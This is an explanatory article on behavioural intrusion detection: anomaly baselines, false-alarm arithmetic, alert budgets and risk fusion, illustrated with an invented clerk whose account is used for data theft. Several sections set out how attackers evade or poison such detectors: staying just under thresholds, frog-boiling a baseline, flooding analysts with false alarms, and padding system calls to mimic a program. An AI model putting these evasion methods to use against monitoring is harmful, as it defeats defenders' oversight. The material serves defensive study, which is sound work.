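# Behavioural intrusion detection under deception, poisoning and concept drift

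## What behavioural detectors do and how they can be misled

Behavioural intrusion detection finds intruders in a computer network by learning what its users and machines normally do and raising an alert when something departs from that pattern. The usual alternative is to use fixed rules. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, called the two approaches anomaly detection and signature detection. In signature detection, experts decide beforehand which behaviour is undesirable and write patterns that match it. These patterns find known attacks quickly but miss attacks that nobody has yet described. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user or computer as suspect, so it has some chance of catching a new attack, or an intruder who signs in with a stolen password and does only what its owner is permitted to do.

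This approach is now called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), where an "entity" may be a laptop, a server or a program. *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (Dey, Velay and colleagues, 2020), by a team at Airbus, describes the usual procedure in two phases. In the learning phase, an algorithm builds a model of normal behaviour, called the baseline. In the inference phase, it compares each new event with the baseline and computes an anomaly score, which measures how far the event departs from normal. A score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert.

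Ines Duarte, an invented employee, pays suppliers' invoices at a manufacturing company. Her account signs in from one laptop on weekdays and opens about 40 files a day on the finance department's shared drive. A very simple baseline is the average number of files opened per day over the last 30 working days. Each day's anomaly score is that day's count minus the baseline, and the detector raises an alert when the score exceeds 25. If a thief with her password copies 400 files on a Tuesday while she opens her usual 40, the count is about 440 and the score is about 400, so the detector alerts. A rule that looks for forbidden actions would miss the theft because the account has permission to open all of those files.

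This is a one-number version of the centroid detector, which Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed mathematically in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. In the full version, each event is a point x made up of many measurements. The baseline is the centre of the n training points, c = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, the score is the distance ‖x − c‖, and the detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a radius r. Larger systems keep many baselines. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built detectors for a simulated company network. One learned what was normal for each person, device, service, job and software container in 16 respects. It flagged pairings that had never occurred before, such as an account on an unfamiliar machine, and volumes far from their mean.

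None of these scores measures hostility. If Ines opens 90 files on the day the auditors come, her account will score 50 even though her work is honest.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Legitimate but unusual activity matters more than one might expect because attacks are so rare. Suppose a network produces a million benign events a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, giving 1,000 false alerts. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) uses the same measure, false alerts per million benign events, to express the burden on analysts. Suppose also that the day's attacks leave ten events in the logs and the detector catches nine. Of the 1,009 alerts the analysts receive, only nine, or 0.9%, are real.

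The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Let p be the share of all events that belong to attacks, d the share of attack events that the detector catches, and f the share of benign events that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alert is real is then

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

When p is tiny, the term with f is much larger than the term with d unless f is also tiny. In the example, catching the tenth attack event raises the share of alerts that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% raises it to about 8%.

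Axelsson calculated this for a small installation with a couple of dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% at the same false-positive rate reduces the share of real alerts only to 58%, so the detection rate again matters little. He suspected that people would stop trusting a system long before most of its alerts were false. No one had run experiments on security staff, but based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, he thought that even one false alarm in every two alarms was too many.

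The calculation treats each event separately, which Axelsson conceded fits anomaly detection less well. A thief in Ines's account will probably do several odd things in an afternoon, and an alert that combines them is more likely to be correct than the formula predicts for an alert on any single event.

### What analysts can afford to read

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reads alerts and decides which to investigate. *SherAgent* (2026) describes one that receives thousands of raw alerts each day. Hundreds still need manual work after filtering, and an analyst spends 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert. At that pace, one analyst can handle 24 to 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift, so the 1,000 false alerts in the example would occupy 21 to 42 analysts for a full shift. Alert volumes vary widely between organisations. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median at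 roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest environments near 1,000, but also cites reports of well over ten thousand.

Every SOC therefore has an alert budget, stated or not, which is the number of false alerts its analysts have time to read each day. Once false alerts reach that limit, the order of the alerts matters as much as the threshold. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) treats alerting as a ranking problem and aims to help analysts find more true alerts in the same working time.

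Canale's measure, recall within an alert budget, takes this limit into account. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector finds. Recall within a budget of B is the share found by going through all alerts from the highest score to the lowest and stopping before the false ones exceed B a day. The ranking of detectors can reverse completely, as these results from Canale's simulation show.

| Detector | False alerts a day at its own threshold | Attacks found at that threshold | Attacks found within 10 false alerts a day |
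|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines alone | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Several detectors' signals combined, rare ones weighted more | 30 | 62% | 49% |

The signatures find just 1% of the attacks even with a budget of 100 false alerts a day, although they look best in the third column. The baselines flag far fewer benign events than the signatures, but with a budget of ten false alerts a day they still miss more than 90% of the attacks. A behavioural score on its own is therefore a weak basis for an alert.

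The simulated network offers favourable conditions, since it logs every layer and keeps every identifier that links one log to another, and Canale regards the positive results as best cases. On a real authentication log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, his detectors found the activity of a hired attack team within the budget only once. In a simulated network ten times as large, recall within the same budget halved, because false alerts increase with the number of machines while the analysts' reading time stays the same.

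The size of the alert budget alone can determine a detector's result. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) studies detectors that trace which program touched which file. In one of its preregistered tests, a detector that caught both attack campaigns with a cap of ten alerts missed both with a cap of five. On another dataset, a cap of ten discarded the two labelled attack alerts because earlier alerts had already filled the queue, even though four of the detector's five models had agreed on them. The paper presents this second case as a counterexample and claims no general failure rate. Even so, the case shows that a recall figure is hard to interpret without the alert budget and the rule for filling it.

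### Deception, poisoning and drift

All of these figures assume that nobody is trying to fool the detector and that Ines's job stays the same.

A thief who knows or guesses the threshold can stay below it. On a day when Ines opens her usual 40 files, he opens another 20. The count is 60 and the score is 20, so the detector raises no alert. If the detector keeps its old average, he has his 400 files after 20 working days. This is deception, also known as evasion or mimicry, which means making an attack look like normal behaviour to a detector whose model does not change. It slows the thief down, and his options are limited because he still has to take the files. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same point about security data in general in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Network traffic or a program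 must still work after the attacker has disguised it, and methods that fool image classifiers often produce traffic or programs that no longer work.

Now suppose that the detector recomputes its average every night from the days it has accepted as normal. The thief raises the count to 65, the highest that passes. That day replaces one of 40 in the 30-day window, so the average rises to 40.8 and the next day's limit to 65.8. If he continues long enough, a day of 400 files will pass as normal. Feeding a detector data that changes what it learns is called poisoning. Doing so slowly, in steps small enough for the detector to accept, is called frog-boiling. How long it takes depends on how the detector weights old data against new and how much of the data the attacker controls.

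Concept drift does not require an attacker. If Ines takes over a colleague's suppliers and begins to open 80 files a day, a detector that still uses her old average of 40 raises an alert every day. Drift can also cause a detector to miss an attack. If the company moves most of its invoices to a web portal and Ines now opens only 15 files a day, a detector using the old average would let a thief open another 50 from her account without raising an alert.

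A growing workload and a patient thief can look alike in the logs. Either can make a count climb from 40 to 80 over several months, and the average alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### A taxonomy of attacks on the detector

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies such attacks, using an intrusion detector as its running example. It uses "intrusion" for an action against a computer system and "attack" for an action against the learning algorithm that guards it, though most writers mix the two terms. The thief commits an intrusion when he copies Ines's files, and he attacks the detector when he nudges her average upwards.

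Their first distinction concerns influence. A causative attack changes the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model, either by slipping past it or by probing it to learn where its limits lie. The second concerns the harm. An integrity attack makes the detector pass an intrusion as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless, and its owners may switch it off. On Ines's account the combinations look like this:

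| | Integrity: the detector misses an intrusion | Availability: the detector becomes useless |
|---|---|---|
| Causative (during training) | The thief raises the daily count slowly until 400 files pass | The thief suppresses log records until the average falls to 10, and her honest days of 40 files raise alerts |
| Exploratory (after training) | The thief keeps each day's count at 65 or below | The thief triggers alert after alert with harmless activity until analysts ignore the account |

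Kloft and Laskov study poisoning that gets a malicious event accepted, which they place in the upper left cell, with mimicry below it. They call the lower right cell a "red herring" attack. This tactic predates computer intrusion detection. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice that a burglar should try an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Barreno and colleagues add a third distinction, specificity, which ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attacker wants one particular intrusion to pass, or wants the detector to fail for one person or service, while an indiscriminate attacker will use any gap. This matters when a defender sets a separate threshold for each account, because an indiscriminate attacker can look for the account with the loosest threshold.

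NIST's current taxonomy, published in March 2025, keeps most of this structure under newer names. Vassilev and colleagues call training-stage attacks "poisoning" and place evasion in the deployment stage. They keep availability and integrity as attacker goals and add privacy, which covers attacks that extract information about the training data or the model. This category includes some of the probing that Barreno and colleagues classed as exploratory attacks. The taxonomy also grades attacker knowledge from white-box (everything about the system) to black-box (at most the answers to the attacker's queries). Kloft and Laskov assumed an attacker near the white-box end, which is reasonable because anyone who can listen to the traffic the detector monitors can train a reasonably accurate copy of its baseline.

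The two vocabularies differ on how to classify the poisoning of centroid-based anomaly detectors, and the difference has practical consequences. Kloft and Laskov count it as an integrity attack, but Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, along with a case in which an attacker imitates faulty sensor signals while an industrial detector retrains to follow drift, so that the detector later misses real attacks. A missed attack is an integrity violation by the 2006 definition, and arguably by NIST's own, which covers forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives.

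The label matters because of the advice attached to it. According to NIST, availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures because it degrades the whole model. Frog-boiling on a single account need not show up there, since the detector may learn to accept theft from that account while judging the company's other accounts exactly as before. It is safer to classify a poisoning attack by its effect (missed attacks or useless alerts) than by the kind of model it targets.

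### The dilemma of a detector that keeps learning

Poisoning was already known to be possible when UEBA products spread. Axelsson had listed, among the drawbacks of anomaly detection, that an attacker might train the system to treat his activities as normal. Barreno and colleagues explained that continuous training makes this easier because an adversary can influence how the model changes, and gradual influence may be hard to notice. But a detector that never retrains isn't a safe alternative, as the example of Ines's new suppliers shows.

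Dey and colleagues lay out the problem in a table with learning methods on one axis and difficulties on the other. Continual learning means updating the model as new data arrive while trying to keep what it learned before. Active learning means choosing which events a human should label, so that a few labels improve the model as much as possible. In joint learning, an attacking system and a defending system train against each other, each using the other's output.

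| | Lack of training data | Deception | Concept drift | Frog-boiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint learning | solves in part | solves | | |
| Continual learning | | | solves | causes |
| Active learning | | | | solves |

From drift onwards, the problems and remedies in the table form a chain. A fixed model goes stale. Continual learning keeps it current but exposes it to frog-boiling, in which an attacker changes behaviour gradually so that the model learns to accept it. Analysts' labels are then supposed to prevent this. The risk from continual learning follows from how such a detector works. The evidence does not support saying that these remedies solve the problems, even for concept drift, where there is no attacker.

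Ndichu and Ozawa compared a frozen model with one that was updated using selected labels, on a stream of network alerts that changed over time. Updating raised recall from 36.1% to 40.3%, but false positives rose by 151%. The updated model caught 3,000 important alerts that the frozen model had missed, but missed 40.1% of those the frozen model had caught, which Ndichu and Ozawa call lost detections. On two smaller streams, the same method lost no detections and slightly reduced false positives. Continual learning can evidently adapt to changes in the data, but overall recall can improve even when the updated model misses many alerts that the old one caught.

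The last step of the chain, from active learning to safety against frog-boiling, is the least certain. In the Airbus design, the detector joins suspicious events into a graph and shows it to an analyst, who marks it as a real attack, a false positive, or dangerous but authorised behaviour, such as an administrator's work. The system retrains on recurring false positives and on a store of past benign events, which it fills mainly by randomly sampling events with low anomaly scores.

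In that setting, the thief who holds Ines's count at 65 never scores high enough to raise an alert, so no analyst sees his days, and their low scores make them eligible for the store of normal behaviour. Labels can stop him only if the system also requests them for events it was about to accept. Ndichu and Ozawa do something similar, using half of their label requests on events whose scores lie closest to the threshold, on either side. A day of 65 files would be a likely choice, but the analyst might not recognise the theft. The account has permission to open the files and the count is only somewhat high, so "benign" is a reasonable answer. That wrong label would help the thief by confirming his data as fit for training.

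Dey and colleagues reported encouraging first results for the speed and incremental training of their feedback layer, but the layer was unfinished, and they left its full evaluation to later work. They had designed a scenario in which an automated attacker gradually corrupts the detector's model of normal behaviour. In their published experiment, however, the intrusion followed a script, and the attacking system carried out only port scans by itself, which look for open connections on a network.

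## Building a detector that joins weak signals into alerts

The builders of a detector first choose logs and turn them into measurable features. The detector then learns baselines and scores each new event. Because a behavioural score on its own is too weak to justify an alert, the detector links events that share a user or a machine, and raises an alert when the linked events together look suspicious enough.

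### Logs and features

The largest logs are not always the most useful. Canale replayed the same simulated period several times, removing one layer of logs each time. One of his better detectors found 28% of the attacks instead of 72% without the records of what programs did on the production servers, such as system calls and network connections. Removing request traces and performance metrics, which made up 14% of all events, did not measurably change detection. Removing the logs of sign-ins, laptops, administrators' work or data storage lowered detection by three to eight percentage points each.

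A detector also needs tables that link identifiers across logs. When Canale withheld the inventory of who owned which device, the detector treated a person's account and laptop as two entities, each with half the evidence. It found about as many attacks as before, but its false alerts rose from 31 to 51 a day.

The next task is to turn log lines into numbers. *Protection d'un système d'information par une intelligence artificielle* (Fauvelle, Dey and Navers, 2018) describes an earlier version of the Airbus detector. It emphasised the order of magnitude of each number, so that a jump from 40 files to 400 counted about as much as one from 4 to 40. It also calculated counts and totals over sliding time windows. Program names and user names have no natural order, so the team replaced them with probabilities estimated from past data. One of these is the probability of a particular action by a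 particular user, given the program that carried it out. Everyday combinations get a high value, while a compiler running for the first time under Ines's account gets a value near zero.

The choice of features limits which attacks a detector can find. Canale's simulated thieves sometimes read whole database tables or copied unusual volumes of data between sites. No pipeline that kept to an alert budget detected this, because no baseline measured those volumes. Canale then added hourly baselines for the rows each account reads from each table and for the data copied between sites. With these baselines, his recommended pipeline detected 29 of 39 such cases without adding false alerts. With baselines that didn't vary by hour, it detected 24, including only 2 of the 14 cases of copying between sites, because heavy nightly backups had widened the range of normal traffic. Canale designed the new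 baselines after seeing which thefts had been missed, so the result is not evidence that the detector would find theft through other channels it doesn't measure.

People still do much of this work. Dey and colleagues acknowledged that the 2020 Airbus system needed an analyst to pick the useful fields and point out recurring nuisances, such as the naming patterns of temporary files.

### A person's own history or the group's

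So far, Ines's baseline has come from her own past. A personal baseline suits people whose work is unusual but steady, such as an auditor who opens 300 files every day. It doesn't help with a new employee, who has no history, and it works badly when a whole department changes its habits at once. Suppose all ten finance clerks open 90 files a day at the end of the year instead of their usual 40. Personal baselines will produce ten false alerts, while comparing each clerk with that day's group average will give all of them a score of zero.

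Comparing a user with a group has the opposite weakness, because it can miss activity that is unusual for that user but normal for the group. If Ines normally opens 40 files and her colleagues average 100, a thief can open another 60 from her account without taking her above the average.

*Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) recommends peer comparison particularly for new users, since people in similar roles tend to behave alike. However, *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) warns that people with the same job title may do different work, and that badly drawn groups lead to false alerts. *Facade* (2024), a detector for insider threats, describes each user by a weighted list of other people instead of a fixed group. The list is refreshed daily and includes the people they meet,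 those whose code they review or who review theirs, and those who share their manager or cost centre. The model does not depend on who the user is, so it needs no retraining when someone joins or changes teams.

Some designs use both kinds of baseline. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tracks each user's activity with a moving average that gives recent days more weight, and scores data exports only when they are unusual both for the user and for people in a similar role. This removes the ten false alerts at the end of the year, but it also lets a thief using a quiet account export as much as busier people in that role usually do. A builder who can handle the extra alerts may therefore prefer to keep the two scores separate.

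### Scoring an event with an autoencoder

Separate baselines for each number cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. The Airbus team first used an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that cuts the data at random values and gives high scores to events that it can separate from the rest in a few cuts. Because they could not train a single Isolation Forest model in parallel on large volumes of data, Fauvelle and his colleagues switched to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it.

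An encoder g turns an event x, made up of n numbers, into a shorter list. A decoder h then tries to rebuild the event from that list, giving x̂ = h(g(x)). Training adjusts the network until it rebuilds normal events well. A common anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the event and its copy:

score = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²] / n.

Suppose Ines opens exactly one file for every invoice she pays, and handles between 20 and 60 invoices a day. An autoencoder that compresses each day to a single number can store the shared value and write it out twice, so a day of 40 files and 40 invoices comes back unchanged and scores 0. On a day with 60 files and 20 invoices, each count is normal for Ines but the combination is unusual. The closest pair the autoencoder can produce is 40 and 40, so each count is off by 20 and the score is (400 + 400)/2 = 400.

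The separate terms of the sum help an analyst understand an alert. According to Dey and colleagues, the error is especially high in the fields responsible for the anomaly, such as the part of a malicious web request that contains the exploit. If Ines's day had ten more fields and the network reproduced all ten correctly, the analyst would know to look at files and invoices rather than the hour or the laptop. The analyst could not tell from the error which of the two numbers was wrong, because both terms are 400. An autoencoder learns how fields vary together, and when they don't fit that pattern, it may spread the error over all of them.

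The size of the error also depends on how the errors in individual fields are combined. In an event with four fields scaled from 0 to 1, one field might be off by 0.6, or all four might be off by 0.15. The sum of the absolute errors (the Manhattan distance) is 0.6 in both cases. The square root of the summed squares (the Euclidean distance) is 0.6 in the first case but only 0.3 in the second. Fauvelle and colleagues therefore measured the error in several ways and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1, using a method they kept confidential. They treated events scoring below 0.1 as normal, those above 0.5 as anomalous, and those in between as either weak signals or just rare events.

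An abnormal event can get a low score. If a thief opens 400 files from Ines's account and also creates 400 false invoice records, the autoencoder in the example stores 400, writes it out twice and gives the day a score of 0. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that any linear autoencoder can fail this way. Such a network projects every event onto a flat surface (in the example, the line where files equal invoices), and any point on that surface has zero error, however far it lies from the training data. They found similar regions of near-perfect reconstruction in small non-linear networks. An autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct points between two groups of normal events, and so miss an anomaly there. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the causes of these failures as insufficiently understood.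 A limit on the number of files would catch the day of 400, which is a good reason to keep simple volume baselines alongside the autoencoder.

### Linking events in the Airbus design

Many products raise an alert when the number of anomalies within a fixed time window exceeds a limit. Fauvelle and colleagues thought this unsuitable for quiet attacks that last for months, and added a correlation phase that builds a graph by linking events with certain values in common, such as the same machine. The system then rates the whole graph by the scores of its events, their number, their timing and the shape of their connections.

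Their test on a real Linux workstation shows why weak signals are worth keeping. They trained the detector on a week of office work. Then the user ran a malicious script, which downloaded the source code of an exploit, compiled it and ran it. The download scored 0.6, the compilation and the exploit 0.29, and the script 0.1. Only the download was clearly anomalous. The script looked almost normal, but it connected the download to everything that followed, and a filter that discarded low scores would have lost that connection. In an early version, the team rounded low scores to zero, which made correlation less effective.

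The 2020 system builds the graph in three stages. The first stage groups events, because starting one application may load dozens of files and reading one large file may produce hundreds of nearly identical records. Learned association rules join events that always occur together, and an autoencoder clusters the nearly identical ones. This stage handled 50,000 events a second on a standard processor and made the graph about a hundred times smaller, while keeping the original events available to the analyst.

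The second stage puts the groups in order. Programs, machines and files become the nodes of the graph, and each action becomes a timestamped arrow from one node to another. Since the arrows follow time, no path can return to its starting point, and an analyst can read a path as a possible sequence of causes and effects.

In the third stage, the system spreads anomaly levels along the arrows. A web browser contacts unknown internet addresses far more often than a command interpreter does, so an unknown address should raise more suspicion about the interpreter. The system therefore favours rare transfers and penalises common ones. It then prunes the paths along which the anomaly level only falls and sends the rest to an analyst.

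Dey and colleagues obtained one prominent subgraph of a few dozen nodes from the two million events in their evaluation data. It contained every collected event from the attack except the least significant, which the system had pruned. This is good evidence that the method can reconstruct an intrusion. But the test involved one planned attack in a simulated company, the paper gives no count of false alerts, and the rule for deciding that a graph deserves attention is secret. *DAEMON* (Dey, Totel and Costé, 2022) reports that Dey's later system reached an F1 score of about 0.9 on several attacks in a laboratory, where F1 balances precision against recall. Neither result can be converted into a number of false alerts a day.

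### Adding up risk

Canale's fusion pipelines use a simpler method with a published formula. They keep a running risk r, between 0 and 1, for each person, device, service or job. Every rule or baseline that fires produces a signal with a score s. The detector first reduces the score according to f, the number of times a day that this rule fires:

w = s/(1 + f/10).

It then updates the risk of the entity concerned:

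r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Each signal of weight w multiplies 1 − r by 1 − w, where r is the entity's risk, so r can approach 1 but never exceed it. While no signals arrive, the risk halves every six hours. The detector raises an alert when r reaches 0.7, provided that two different signals contributed or one had a weight of at least 0.5.

Suppose Ines's account signs in from an unfamiliar machine. This signal scores 0.8 and its rule fires twice a day, so its weight is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. The account also opens a folder it has never used. That signal scores 0.75 and its rule fires five times a day, so its weight is 0.75/1.5 = 0.50. Neither weight reaches the alert line of 0.7 alone, but if the signals arrive together, the risk is 1 − (0.33 × 0.50), or about 0.83, and the detector raises an alert. A signal that scores 0.8 under a rule that fires 90 times a day has a weight of only 0.08, so 15 such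 signals would have to arrive in quick succession to raise an alert.

Canale tested this accumulation with sets of three faint anomalies, placed on the same person or service a few hours apart. Fixed signatures detected 25% of the sets. The risk formula detected 70%, with about 30 false alerts a day. Behaviour baselines alone flagged at least one anomaly in 87% of the sets, but with hundreds of false alerts a day, so an analyst would have been unlikely to reach the real ones.

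Most of this advantage comes from the discount for frequent rules. When Canale added up the scores, his detector found 2% of attacks with a limit of ten false alerts a day. Using the formula for r raised this to 10% without the discount and 49% with it. A model that learned from labelled attacks how to combine the signals did 14 percentage points better than the discounted formula on the worlds used to test both, but few organisations have enough labelled attacks to train one.

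Microsoft uses the same idea to order the queue of incidents in its Defender product. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe an incident as a collection of components, such as the type of detection, the attack technique and the importance of the machine. Each component c adds to the incident's score in proportion to

log((N + 1)/(n_c + 1)),

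where N is the number of past incidents and n_c the number that contained c. Repeats of the same component add less and less. When experts reviewed the queues of 1,000 organisations, they agreed with 92.8% of the incidents that the system had ranked in the top ten. The system orders incidents that other tools have already detected, so this figure says nothing about attacks they missed.

A signal's rarity is an unreliable measure of its danger. Freitas and colleagues found that rules written by customers can attach rare labels to harmless alerts, and Microsoft's researchers mostly use manual corrections to lower the weight of such components. A common signal can also be important. In one of Canale's tests, employees began installing 300 new harmless programs a day. The signal "program never seen before" lost most of its weight, and the detector's success rate against attacks with new malicious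 programs fell from 70% to 5%. An attacker could try to cause the same effect deliberately by triggering a rule with harmless activity before carrying out an attack that would trigger it. Microsoft monitors how often each component occurs, partly for this reason.

### From 7% to 71%

Canale ran eleven families of pipelines on the same data, which covered ten simulated 36-hour periods and 26 types of attack. With at most ten false alerts a day, behaviour baselines alone found 7% of the attacks, while the best pipeline found 71%.

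| Pipeline | False alerts a day at its own threshold | Attacks found within 10 false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 270 | 3% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 7% |
| Baselines and rules, fused without the rarity discount | 290 | 10% |
| Baselines and rules, fused over a graph without the discount | 688 | 18% |
| Baselines and rules, fused with the discount | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned rules, no fusion | 62 | 52% |
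| Baselines and tuned rules, fused with the discount | 11 | 63% |
| The same signals and discount, fused over a graph | 19 | 71% |

"Tuned" rules have exceptions for particular people and machines. The system learns these during a 12-hour warm-up by noting where each rule fires on benign activity. SOCs maintain such exceptions by hand. Comparing the baselines' 7% with the best pipeline's 71% is a little unfair to the baselines, because the pipeline also had well-maintained rules, which found 52% without any fusion. Fusing the rules with the baselines added 11 points, and the graph added another 8.

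In the graph, entities that occur together in events are neighbours, and a signal on one entity passes 40% of its weight to each neighbour. Suppose Ines's account has a signal of weight 0.50, and two machines it uses each have a signal of weight 0.67. Each machine passes 0.27 to the account. If the usual formula combines the three, the account's risk is 1 − (0.50 × 0.73 × 0.73), or about 0.73, which is enough for an alert. Without the graph, the risk would be 0.50.

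Linking entities in a graph helps most with attacks that leave traces in several layers of the company's systems. With the same signals and the same budget of ten false alerts a day, adding the links raised detection of these attacks from 62% to 81%, but detection of attacks confined to one layer rose only from 63% to 66%. A server that everyone uses would spread suspicion to everyone, so Canale's graph passes no suspicion through entities with more than 150 neighbours. When he lowered this limit to 50 in an untuned version, false alerts fell from 633 to 368 a day, but recall also fell, from 76% to 70%.

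The graph also makes more work for analysts because it spreads suspicion, so one attack can raise alerts on a person, a laptop and a service at the same time. Canale's recommended pipeline, which uses the graph, opened 4.3 case files for each attack it detected, compared with 2.2 for fusion without a graph. He suggested merging related alerts into a single incident but did not build this. Microsoft already merges alerts this way for hundreds of thousands of companies. *GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) reports that 99% of the Microsoft system's links between alerts were correct, based on customer feedback and expert investigations.

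The 71% is also an average over two groups of attacks with very different detection rates. Canale wrote and tuned his rules when 16 of the 26 attack types existed, and added the other ten types afterwards. At its own threshold, tuned graph fusion found 97% of attacks of the original types and 30% of the new ones. The tuned rules alone found 85% and 22%. Fusion made better use of the available signals, but it could not make up for missing ones when no rule or baseline responded to an attack.

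### How long to remember risk

The two signals on Ines's account gave a risk of 0.83 when they arrived together. If the folder access comes twelve hours after the sign-in, the first signal has halved twice, from 0.67 to 0.17, and the new risk is 1 − (0.83 × 0.50), or about 0.58, which is too low to cause an alert. If the order is reversed, the weaker signal fades instead, from 0.50 to 0.125, and the risk reaches 1 − (0.875 × 0.33), or about 0.71, just above the alert threshold. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the detector gives full weight only to the latest signal. When the stronger signal comes first, the second must follow within about four and a half hours to cause an alert.

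A patient attacker can take advantage of this. If he causes one signal of weight 0.50 every day, the risk just after each signal settles at

0.50/(1 − 0.50 × 2^(−24/H)),

where H is the half-life in hours. With a half-life of six hours this is 0.52, so he can continue for a year without an alert. Even a half-life of 24 hours brings it only to 0.67. With 48 hours it reaches 0.77, and the detector would catch him on the third day. How long a detector remembers risk therefore decides which slow attacks it can see.

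A longer memory also accumulates more of honest users' unusual behaviour. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alerts rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and the share of attacks found within the alert budget fell from 56% to 33%. Fauvelle and colleagues designed their correlation phase to connect events over months, but did not test it over such a period. In their simulated attack, all the events in the reconstructed chain occurred within a fifteen-hour period on a single day.

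Some update rules discard earlier evidence more abruptly than their designers may have intended. Uppuluri, Noushad and Kumar (2026), in *A Consensus-Bayesian Framework for Detecting Malicious Activity in Enterprise Directory Access Graphs*, update the probability p of an anomaly at each step to Lp/(Lp + (1 − L)(1 − p)). Here L depends on how much the disagreement among users' access patterns has just increased. A single interval without an increase makes L 0, which sets p to 0. If each result is the starting point for the next update, p then stays at 0, and the detector would miss every later anomaly unless its builders kept p above some small minimum.

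Canale advises keeping the main memory short and giving slow attacks a separate detector with a longer horizon. This can work because steady theft adds up faster than random variation. Suppose Ines's daily file count normally varies around 40 with a standard deviation of 8, and a thief opens 20 extra files every day. The daily excess is 2.5 standard deviations, which is unremarkable in a large company. Over 20 working days the excess grows to 400 files, while the standard deviation of the total, if the days are independent, grows only to 8 × √20, or about 36. The monthly total is then 11 standard deviations too high, provided the baseline has not absorbed the extra files.

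## Testing against attackers who imitate normal behaviour

A thief who takes 20 files a day from Ines's account is relying on each day's activity to look normal. His success depends on what he has to do, what he knows about the detector and how long he can wait. A defender can test all three factors while keeping the detector's model fixed, which separates the effects of deception from those of poisoning.

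### The attacker's problem

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) defines the problem using two sets. A contains every sequence of actions that the detector accepts without an alert, and M contains every sequence that achieves the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when at least one sequence belongs to both sets (A ∩ M ≠ ∅). If the detector compares a score with a threshold, A contains every sequence whose scores all stay at or below the threshold.

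On Ines's account, M contains every way of copying 400 files, and A contains every series of days with 65 files or fewer. These sets overlap, so the thief can succeed by spreading the copying over enough days. But he still has to open the files, and if they are in a folder that Ines has never used, a baseline for folders will flag him however slowly he copies them.

He also has to find the overlap. Suppose again that Ines's daily count varies around 40 with a standard deviation of 8, and that the detector's limit stays at 65. A thief who can read the day's log waits until she has gone home and then brings the count up to 65. This gets him about 25 files a day, and he finishes in 16 working days without causing an alert. A thief who can't see her count has to guess how many files he can take. If the counts follow a normal distribution and the days are independent, his chances are as follows.

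| Extra files a day | Working days needed for 400 files | Chance of no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40 | 29% |
| 5 | 80 | 61% |
| 2 | 200 | 67% |

Spreading the theft over more days helps the attacker a great deal at first and then hardly at all, because Ines's own busiest days occasionally exceed the limit and a longer theft includes more of them. Slowing down does help against a detector that adds up the excess over time, since the 400 extra files amount to 11 standard deviations over 20 days but only 3.5 over 200.

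### Imitating a program's system calls

Wagner and Soto studied detectors that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. They attacked pH, a detector that learns the six-call sequences a program normally makes and counts sequences it has not seen before.

They assumed that the attacker has the detector's code. He can approximate its baseline by running the same software himself, because a program behaves much the same on any machine with the same version and configuration. They also assumed that he can take over the program unnoticed, since the takeover often involves no system call.

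The attack works by padding. Let M₁, …, Mₙ be the calls that do the damage and N the set of calls that an attacker can make without any relevant effect. Every sequence of the form

N\* M₁ N\* M₂ N\* … N\* Mₙ N\*

does the same damage, where N\* means any number of calls from N. Nearly every system call qualified for N, partly because the detectors ignored whether a call had succeeded. A finite-state machine, which is a set of states with permitted steps between them, can represent both the detector and the padded attack. A program can therefore search for a sequence that belongs to both, and in these experiments the search took less than a second.

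Wagner and Soto started with an existing attack on a file-transfer server that made 15 system calls. Their search found no version the detector would accept, because the baseline left no way to reach three of those calls. The original attack opened an interactive command line, but adding an administrator account might serve an attacker just as well and did not need the three calls, so they switched to that. After a few hours of work they had a sequence of more than 130 calls, eight of which did the damage. It produced no mismatches, so a stricter threshold would not have caught it.

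The baseline had blocked one attack script but not the attacker's broader goal. A defender who tests only known scripts would have stopped after the first search and judged the detector safe.

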